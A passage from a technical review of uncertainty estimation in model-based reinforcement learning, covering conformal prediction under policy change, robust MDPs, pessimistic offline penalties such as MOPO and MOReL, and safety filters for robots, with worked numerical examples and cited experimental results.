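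*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026), which applies the method to learned dynamics, describes it as "distribution-free", meaning that the guarantee holds whatever distribution the data follow, as long as they are exchangeable. The interval can still change with the distribution, so it isn't distribution-insensitive. Suppose a model always predicts that a robot won't slip, and its error is 10 when the robot slips and 0 otherwise. With many calibration cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, $q$ is almost certainly 0 if the robot slips on 5% of its tries and 10 if it slips on 15%. The possible outcomes are the same in both cases, but the interval changes because their frequencies differ.

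The guarantee also holds only on average over all inputs. In the hallway, the agent enters the prize location on a small share of its steps. A planning agent most needs a warning on those steps, but 90% intervals could miss the outcome on all of them and still meet the guarantee.

Coverage is also harder to guarantee over a whole rollout than at a single step. The simplest way to get 90% coverage over ten steps together is to require 99% at each step, which takes at least 99 calibration cases. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* uses a tighter method that calibrates a whole trajectory at once. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) also works with whole trajectories and bounds how far real trajectories stray from those of an approximate model.

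### When the policy changes

Exchangeability often fails in practice. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that intervals can then be misleading and fall short of their nominal coverage. A learning agent breaks exchangeability itself, because each policy improvement changes which states and actions it encounters.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which calibration turns a safe controller into an unsafe one. A system starts at a random position $x$ between 0 and 1 and must stay at or above 0. The model predicts that $x$ changes at a rate equal to the control input $u$, but the real rate is $-(1+x)u$, so the model has the direction wrong. The calibration policy always uses $u = -0.3$, which actually moves the system away from the unsafe region below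 0. Over two time units, the 90% bound on the model's error is about 1.34.

A new controller then uses this bound as a safety margin. To stay safe under an error of up to 1.34, it picks an input of at least 0.84 at every starting position. The model predicts that these inputs move the system away from 0, but they actually move it toward 0, and it crosses 0 from almost every starting position. The bound was correct for the old policy, but the model's error always exceeds 1.34 under the new policy that the bound was used to create.

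Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues propose recalibrating after each policy change and widening the bound by the largest increase in error that the change could cause. This restores a guarantee, but it requires limits on how fast the real dynamics vary between nearby states and actions. The theoretical margin grows exponentially with the length of the trajectory. They also assume that the policy changes smoothly, whereas a greedy agent can switch from left to right after a single update.

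Another option is to reweight the calibration data. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) describes weighted conformal prediction, which weights each case by how much more likely it is under the new distribution. If the old policy chose an action 10% of the time in some state and the new one chooses it 50% of the time, those cases count five times as much. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that an agent usually has to estimate these ratios, which can reduce coverage. If the old policy never took an action, there are no cases to reweight. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead uses conformal methods to choose a policy that performs well while keeping expected risk within a set limit.

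Planning can break exchangeability even if the agent never changes how it acts. The hallway agents acted at random, but their simulated rollouts followed the greedy policy and continued from predicted states. Errors on the real steps are therefore not exchangeable with errors on the simulated ones.

### Correcting the estimate from observed errors

Adaptive conformal inference drops exchangeability and adjusts the intervals as outcomes arrive. After each step it updates its working miss rate:

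$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t).$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the last interval missed and 0 if it didn't. With a target of $\alpha = 0.2$ and a step size of $\lambda = 0.05$, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.04, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.01. Over $T$ steps, the share of misses differs from 20% by at most $17/T$, which is 17 percentage points after 100 steps and 1.7 after 1,000. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) uses an adaptive method of this kind because data from a moving system easily violate exchangeability.

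*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) combines adaptive intervals with a worst-case calculation. Its safety filter compares the model's predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next camera image. The filter uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, then searches within that radius for the state with the lowest safety value. If that value is too low, the filter overrides the robot's action.

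In one test, a simulated car entered a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Ensemble disagreement was no higher inside the patch than outside, so it gave no warning before the collision. If the images don't show that the patch is slippery, no measure based only on the model's inputs could warn of it. The observed error rose as soon as the car entered, and the new filter steered it away.

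The results with a simulated robot arm were more mixed. The arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under ordinary conditions, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures. When they delayed the camera images or changed the model's time step, their filter kept the highest success rate, but an ensemble-based filter had fewer failures. That filter, from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), treats a state as unsafe if disagreement within the ensemble passes a conformally calibrated threshold. It often stalled the arm before the task was complete.

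The method's formal guarantee is weak. It assumes that new trajectories are exchangeable with the calibration trajectories, but the filter can violate this assumption by intervening. With the settings for the arm, the guarantee also allows at least 30% of the real states to fall outside the radius. In addition, the method becomes cautious only after an error. MVE could use the method to check one-step predictions against real steps, but an agent never observes the outcomes of simulated actions that it doesn't take.

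### Combining ranges with disagreement

An agent could cover both inadequacy and missing data by using an ensemble whose members each predict bounds, and taking the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound across them. On the wet floor, every member would bound the target between −2 and 8, so the range would be 10 even though the members agree. In an unfamiliar room, three members might bound the robot's movement between 0.9 and 1.1, between 1.6 and 1.9, and between 2.7 and 3.2. No member's range exceeds 0.5, but the combined range is 2.3. Singh's results suggest that each member should continue from its own boxes and that the agent should combine only the final bounds on the TD target.

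Talvitie and colleagues call for adding epistemic uncertainty to their bounds but don't test it. On Acrobot, Abbas and colleagues found that an ensemble's total variance, the variance version of this idea, tracked the model's error best, but they didn't plan with it.

The closest tests come from robot safety. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe UPSi, a filter that uses a probabilistic ensemble to compute the set of states a robot could reach and keeps plans to regions where the ensemble members agree. A simplified version substantially reduced failures during training. But the underlying framework assumes that the model has enough capacity, so this doesn't test whether the filter protects against an inadequate model. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) presents a controller that predicts how other moving agents will behave. When their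 behaviour looks unfamiliar, the controller switches to a constraint based on everywhere they could go. Neither method weights TD targets by a combined range.

Researchers could test this directly in the hallway by withholding all data from a few positions, while the model's missing input still causes errors at the prize, and then comparing BBI, ensemble disagreement and the combined range. The combined range should work best if the ensemble members' predictions differ at the withheld positions. It would still fail if they all made the same wrong prediction there, as the five regression trees would on the ice.

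## Whether worst-case estimates help other planners

BBI calculates the lowest and highest possible TD target, but the agent uses these bounds only to weight the target. Other planners use worst-case estimates to lower rewards or choose actions, and this pessimism has often helped them. That is evidence for distribution-insensitive inference only if pessimism helped because their models' probabilities were wrong.

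### Discounting, penalizing and choosing

Suppose a robot can take a familiar route worth 5 or an unfamiliar one that its model predicts is worth 8, with possible values from 2 to 10. A selective planner gives the prediction less weight and relies more on the one-step target from real experience. That target might be 4 or 9, so uncertainty doesn't by itself lower the route's estimated value.

An agent that penalizes uncertainty subtracts some multiple of it from the predicted reward. If it subtracts half the range, the unfamiliar route is worth 4 and the agent avoids it. If it subtracts a quarter, the route is worth 6 and the agent takes it. An agent that chooses the route with the best worst outcome takes the familiar one, whose worst outcome is 5 rather than 2, whatever the model predicts on average.

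If the bounds are too wide, the selective planner learns more slowly, but it can still learn the route's value from real experience. An agent that penalizes the route or plans for its worst outcome may never take it, and so may never find out that its estimate was wrong. Such an agent needs tighter bounds than BBI does. However, an agent that learns from a fixed dataset collects no new experience, so it has no real target to fall back on for an action missing from the data. Lowering that action's value is then one of the few protections left.

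### Planning against a set of probabilities

An interval Markov decision process, a framework from 2000, gives each transition a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number. Robust Markov decision processes, whose standard theory dates from 2005, allow any set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of possible distributions over the next state. The agent plans as if an opponent picked the worst distribution in the set after seeing the agent's action. This gives the robust Bellman equation:

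$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big].$$

Suppose a robot is either free or stuck, and once stuck it earns nothing more. While free, it can drive carefully, which earns 1 per step and never gets it stuck, or drive fast, which earns 2 but gets it stuck with probability $p$. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, careful driving is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ and fast driving is worth $2/(0.1+0.9p)$. If the best estimate of $p$ is 0.1, fast driving is worth 10.5, so an ordinary planner drives fast. If $p$ could be anywhere between 0.05 and 0.3, the worst case for fast driving is 5.4, so a robust planner drives carefully. Compared with fast driving, careful driving is worth 0.5 less if $p$ is 0.1 and 4.6 more if $p$ is 0.3.

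With more possible next states, the opponent first gives each state its minimum probability, then hands out the rest from the worst state upwards. For example, suppose three next states are worth 0, 5 and 10, with probabilities in the intervals [0.1, 0.4], [0.2, 0.6] and [0.2, 0.7]. The minimums add up to 0.5. The opponent raises the worst state to 0.4 and the middle one to 0.4, which leaves the best at 0.2, so the worst-case average is 4. Starting from the best state instead gives a best-case average of 8.

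If every interval runs from 0 to 1, the opponent puts all the probability on the worst state, and the estimate becomes distribution-insensitive. The worst and best averages are then 0 and 10, the ends of the range. Narrower intervals let an agent use partial knowledge of the probabilities. In the earlier rollout, the target is 8, or −2 if the robot slips. If the robot knows that it slips at random on at most 5% of tries, the average target lies between 7.5 and 8. The robot could then use a prediction that it would reject if the range were 10 wide instead of 0.5.

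But the interval has to contain the probability that applies now. On a rainy day, the robot's probability of slipping on the wet floor is 100%, but it slipped on only 0.1% of its past visits. An interval from 0 to 5% is wide compared with that past rate, but it excludes the rainy-day probability, so on a rainy day it is as misleading as the variance was.

### Why robust policies are overcautious

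The robust Bellman equation can handle one state and action at a time because it assumes rectangularity, meaning that the opponent's choice of probabilities for one state and action doesn't restrict its choice for any other. Without some such structure, finding the best robust policy is computationally intractable in general. But rectangularity doesn't account for how one unknown quantity can affect many states at once.

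Suppose a robot delivers a parcel and returns in a steady wind of unknown direction. It uses 4 units of energy on the leg against the wind and none on the other, so the round trip takes 4 units whichever way the wind blows. In a rectangular model, the opponent can reverse the wind halfway, which raises the worst case to 8 units. A robust planner would therefore choose a sheltered route that takes 5 units, even though that route always uses more energy.

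BBI's bounds have the same slack because each simulated step adds its own worst case. Without discounting, BBI would give the windy trip a range of 8 when the true range is 0. The agent would then ignore a good prediction, but it wouldn't learn to avoid the trip.

### Penalties for learning from a fixed dataset

In 2020, two methods made pessimism a standard part of offline learning with models. One of them, MOPO, starts from an exact formula for the error in a policy's predicted return. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, define $G(s,a)$ as the average true value of the next state under the model minus the average under the real dynamics. If $\eta$ is the policy's real return and $\tilde\eta$ the return that the model predicts, then

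$$\tilde\eta - \eta = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,G(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where the states and actions come from rollouts in the model.

The agent can't compute $G$, because it doesn't know the true values. But suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an estimate $u(s,a)$ is never smaller than the mismatch between the predicted and real next-state distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1. No state is worth more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, so $G$ can't exceed $u/(1-\gamma)$ in size. The agent can then replace each reward with

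$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

and the penalized return in the model will never exceed the real return. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\lambda$ is 9, so a mismatch of only 0.05 costs 0.45 per step, almost half the largest possible reward. Yu and colleagues also prove that the resulting policy does at least as well as any other policy minus twice that policy's total penalty. A policy that stays close to the data has a small penalty, so the agent should do about as well as whoever collected the data, or better.

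This argument is similar to the one for BBI. $G$ is an error in values, so an error in a variable that affects no values doesn't count. But the practical algorithm lacks this advantage. It trains an ensemble of networks that each predict a normal distribution, and uses the largest standard deviation any member predicts as $u$. Like 1SPV, this measures uncertainty about predicted states and rewards, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it has no theoretical guarantee. According to *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a provably correct version would need a penalty of about the size of the largest possible value for every state and action outside the data. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards up to 1, that penalty is about 10, which effectively rules out those states and actions.

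MOReL, the other method, bans steps that are too uncertain. It compares the next states predicted by every pair of ensemble members, and if the largest difference exceeds a threshold, it ends the simulated rollout in a state with a negative reward. MOPO's softer penalty lets the agent take a few uncertain steps and then return to states where uncertainty is lower.

The penalty mattered in Yu and colleagues' experiments. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot had to run at 30 degrees to the direction it ran in the data. MOPO's average return was 2,531, compared with 19 without the penalty and 2,256 with a penalty based on ensemble disagreement. Using the largest predicted standard deviation in the ensemble instead of the average mattered much less. In a task where a simulated cheetah had to jump, the largest gave a return of 4,141 and the average gave 4,166, over three runs each.

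### A maximum over models is not a bound

MOPO and MOReL both use the word "maximum", but neither measures the range of possible outcomes. MOPO uses the largest standard deviation predicted by any member of its ensemble. A standard deviation shrinks as the predicted probability of a rare slip falls, and if the members agree, the largest value is the same as each member's own.

MOReL's measure misses the slip if the members agree about it. MOPO's measure ignores disagreement between members, so if three members predict movements of 0, 5 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the penalty is based on the 0.1.

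The largest difference between ensemble members also depends on how many there are. If their predictions are independent draws from the same normal distribution, the average gap between the highest and lowest is about 2.1 standard deviations with four members and 3.5 with fifteen, even though the set of possible outcomes is the same. The real outcome can lie outside all the predictions, however many members there are. In Singh's tests on a four-legged robot, errors exceeded what the ensemble's disagreement implied even after a single step.

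### Maximum or variance

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared six penalties on the same ensembles. In one test, they trained models on one dataset and measured the models' errors on data that other policies had collected in the same environment. A second test targeted the errors that a planner would exploit. They trained policies inside a model without any penalty, kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed those policies' model-generated steps in the real simulator.

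The table gives each measure's rank correlation with the model's true squared error, averaged over datasets. "Ensemble" measures combine the members' predicted variances with the disagreement among their means.

| Measure | HalfCheetah, new data | Hopper, new data | HalfCheetah, exploited model | Hopper, exploited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
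| Largest pairwise difference (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

The ensemble measures score highest in every column, though by no more than 0.08. The other two penalties, which depend on the details of each member's predicted distribution, do much worse, with correlations between −0.02 and 0.50. Lu and colleagues conclude that penalties should rely less on such details. The best measures are a variance and its square root, so this result is not an argument for ignoring probabilities.

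The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of taking a maximum. MOPO's measure uses only predicted variance, MOReL's uses only disagreement, and the ensemble measures use both. The ensemble measures may do better because they combine the two, which Abbas and colleagues had also found to track error best on Acrobot. In their jumping experiment, Yu and colleagues compared a maximum with an average of the same quantity and found no clear difference.

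Lu and colleagues then used an automatic search to choose the type of penalty, its weight, the rollout length and the number of models for each of 12 standard datasets. The search chose an ensemble measure for nine datasets, MOPO's measure for three and MOReL's for none. The average score rose from 34.2 for their own run of MOPO to 65.2, on a scale where 0 is random and 100 is expert behaviour. Much of this gain did not come from the type of penalty. On one Hopper dataset, the score rose from 24.9 to 105.8 even though the search kept MOPO's measure. It chose a weight of 39 and rollouts of 43 steps, whereas MOPO had tried only 1 and 5 for each.

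All of these tasks are deterministic, which Lu and colleagues note is true of offline work with models in general. This comparison includes no measurements of the range of outcomes possible under a single model, or of the range of TD targets.

### Worst cases in a bargaining game

*Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen and Wellman, 2026) comes closer to measuring a range of targets. Nguyen and Wellman train agents for a game in which two players, each with private values for a pool of items, take turns making offers on how to divide it. The agents learn from 500, 1,000 or 2,000 recorded games, in which the players acted either at random or according to strategies close to equilibrium. Nguyen and Wellman judge the result by its regret, which is how much a player could gain by switching strategy while the opponent keeps the same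 one.

The method uses worst-case estimates twice. While training a strategy, it applies a penalty equal to a multiple of the largest difference between any two ensemble members' predicted rewards. It then takes the lowest and highest total payoffs that any member predicts, and chooses how often to play each strategy so as to reduce the worst-case regret. These payoffs cover the whole game, so errors that don't change them don't affect this choice.

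The full method had lower average regret over ten trials on each of the six datasets than a version without pessimism, when both used the same standard rule for choosing the final mix of strategies. With 2,000 random games, for example, its regret was 1.66, compared with 3.28 without pessimism. With 1,000 near-equilibrium games, the regrets were 1.10 and 1.19, a difference well within the noise. The reward penalties were less reliable without the payoff bounds, reducing average regret on the three datasets of random play but increasing it on the three of near-equilibrium play.

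Too much pessimism also increased regret. In one set of trials, regret was 2.26 with a penalty weight of 2, 2.12 with a weight of 4 and 3.75 with a weight of 6. Strong penalties made the predicted payoffs more accurate but kept the agents away from valuable strategies.

These results suggest that the range of predicted payoffs can be useful in a planner very different from MVE. They don't show that a range works better than a variance, because the main experiments include no variance penalty. The range is the gap between the lowest and highest payoffs predicted by different ensemble members, so it is zero if all the members make the same mistake.

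### When search fails with an accurate model

Pessimism can also help an agent whose model is good. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that try many action sequences in a learned model before each real step, then take the first action of a promising sequence.

In the first case, the model is perfect. At each step of a chain, one of ten actions moves the agent forward and the other nine trap it in a worthless state. If the agent tries 1,000 random sequences, its chance of finding a good one is 63% with three steps and about one in ten million with ten steps. Uncertainty estimates can't help here, because there is no uncertainty to estimate. However, following the correct value function would solve the problem, and practical methods don't choose their sequences purely at random.

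The main experiments compared two agents with similar networks: TD-MPC2, which normally uses search, and MR.Q, which learns a model only to help it represent states. Chang and colleagues added TD-MPC2's search procedure to MR.Q. On a task where a hopper has to stand, TD-MPC2's average prediction error was more than eight times MR.Q's, yet search raised TD-MPC2's score by 236 and lowered MR.Q's by 28. Across the 17 tasks in this comparison, search helped MR.Q only on the four-legged Ant.

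Chang and colleagues attribute the damage to the value function. The agent uses search to choose actions when collecting data, but updates its values using actions from a separate policy network. It therefore has to estimate the values of actions it has rarely tried, and some of these estimates are too high. In their experiments, adding search to MR.Q increased overestimation in nearly every environment.

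Their remedy is a worst-case value estimate. The agent trains ten value functions and uses the lowest estimate. With this change and a few smaller ones, MR.Q with search scored best on three of four benchmark suites. Going back to two value functions cut its score on the Gym suite from 1.54 to about 0.9, where 1 is the score of a standard model-free algorithm.

The earlier example, which involves no model, shows why this works. All ten actions were worth 5, but the highest estimate averaged about 6.5. If the agent has ten independent estimates for each action and keeps the lowest, the best-looking action's estimate averages about 4.3, so the agent now underestimates the action's value instead of overestimating it.

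The success of taking a minimum over value functions is therefore weak evidence about model inadequacy. But the study doesn't show that model errors were harmless either, because it compares average errors. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a model with small average errors still failed completely because it got one rare event wrong.

### When repairing the model works better than filtering it

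Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, examined model-based policy optimization (MBPO), Janner and colleagues' method for training an agent on short simulated rollouts. MBPO had done no better than a random policy on seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control problems, though its model-free base algorithm, SAC, learned easily on most of the suite. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil used single-step rollouts, so compounding errors can't explain the failure.

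They found two faults in how MBPO trains its model. The networks predict the next state and the reward together, and the two differ so much in scale that training neglected the reward. On a task where a humanoid has to stand up, the model predicted rewards near zero when the real ones were clearly positive. The agent's training data was 95% simulated, so it learned values that were far too low. The networks also predicted the change in the state instead of the next state itself, which inflated their predicted variance on this task. Putting all the targets on the same scale and predicting the next state directly let the agent beat SAC on five of the seven tasks, but neither change was enough alone.

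Two methods that use uncertainty estimates, MACURA and M2AC, failed on the humanoid task with the original model and succeeded with the repaired one. MACURA, the Aachen group's method, discards simulated steps with high disagreement. M2AC keeps the half of the steps with the least disagreement and subtracts a penalty from their rewards. If those rewards are already too low, the penalty makes them even lower.

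The uncertainty estimates did not detect this model error, so the case supports the worry behind distribution-insensitive inference more than it contradicts it. All the ensemble members trained on the same badly scaled targets, so they could easily have the same error. If a BBI agent had stored the lowest and highest real rewards for similar inputs, its bounds would probably have been wide, and it would have relied on its one-step targets, which contain real rewards. At best, though, it would then have learned about as fast as a model-free agent, and the repaired model did better than that on five tasks.

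Both filters were mild, which weakens the evidence against filtering. M2AC's penalty was a thousandth of the disagreement. MACURA's threshold was five times a running average of the 95th percentile of disagreement after one simulated step. The rollouts lasted only one step, so almost every step would normally fall below that threshold. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil took the settings from the range in MACURA's original experiments and did not retune them for this task.

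The repair failed on two tasks with a one-legged hopper, possibly because the model really was inadequate. The hopper's touch sensor readings jump when its foot meets the ground, but the model predicts a single normal distribution for each variable, which can't represent two separate possibilities. After Barkley and Fridovich-Keil removed the sensor readings, the agent matched SAC on the standing task but still fell short on the hopping task. Outcome bounds could cover both contact and no contact without representing the probability of either. The standing task would therefore be a useful test for BBI, because the task wasn't designed to make variance fail.
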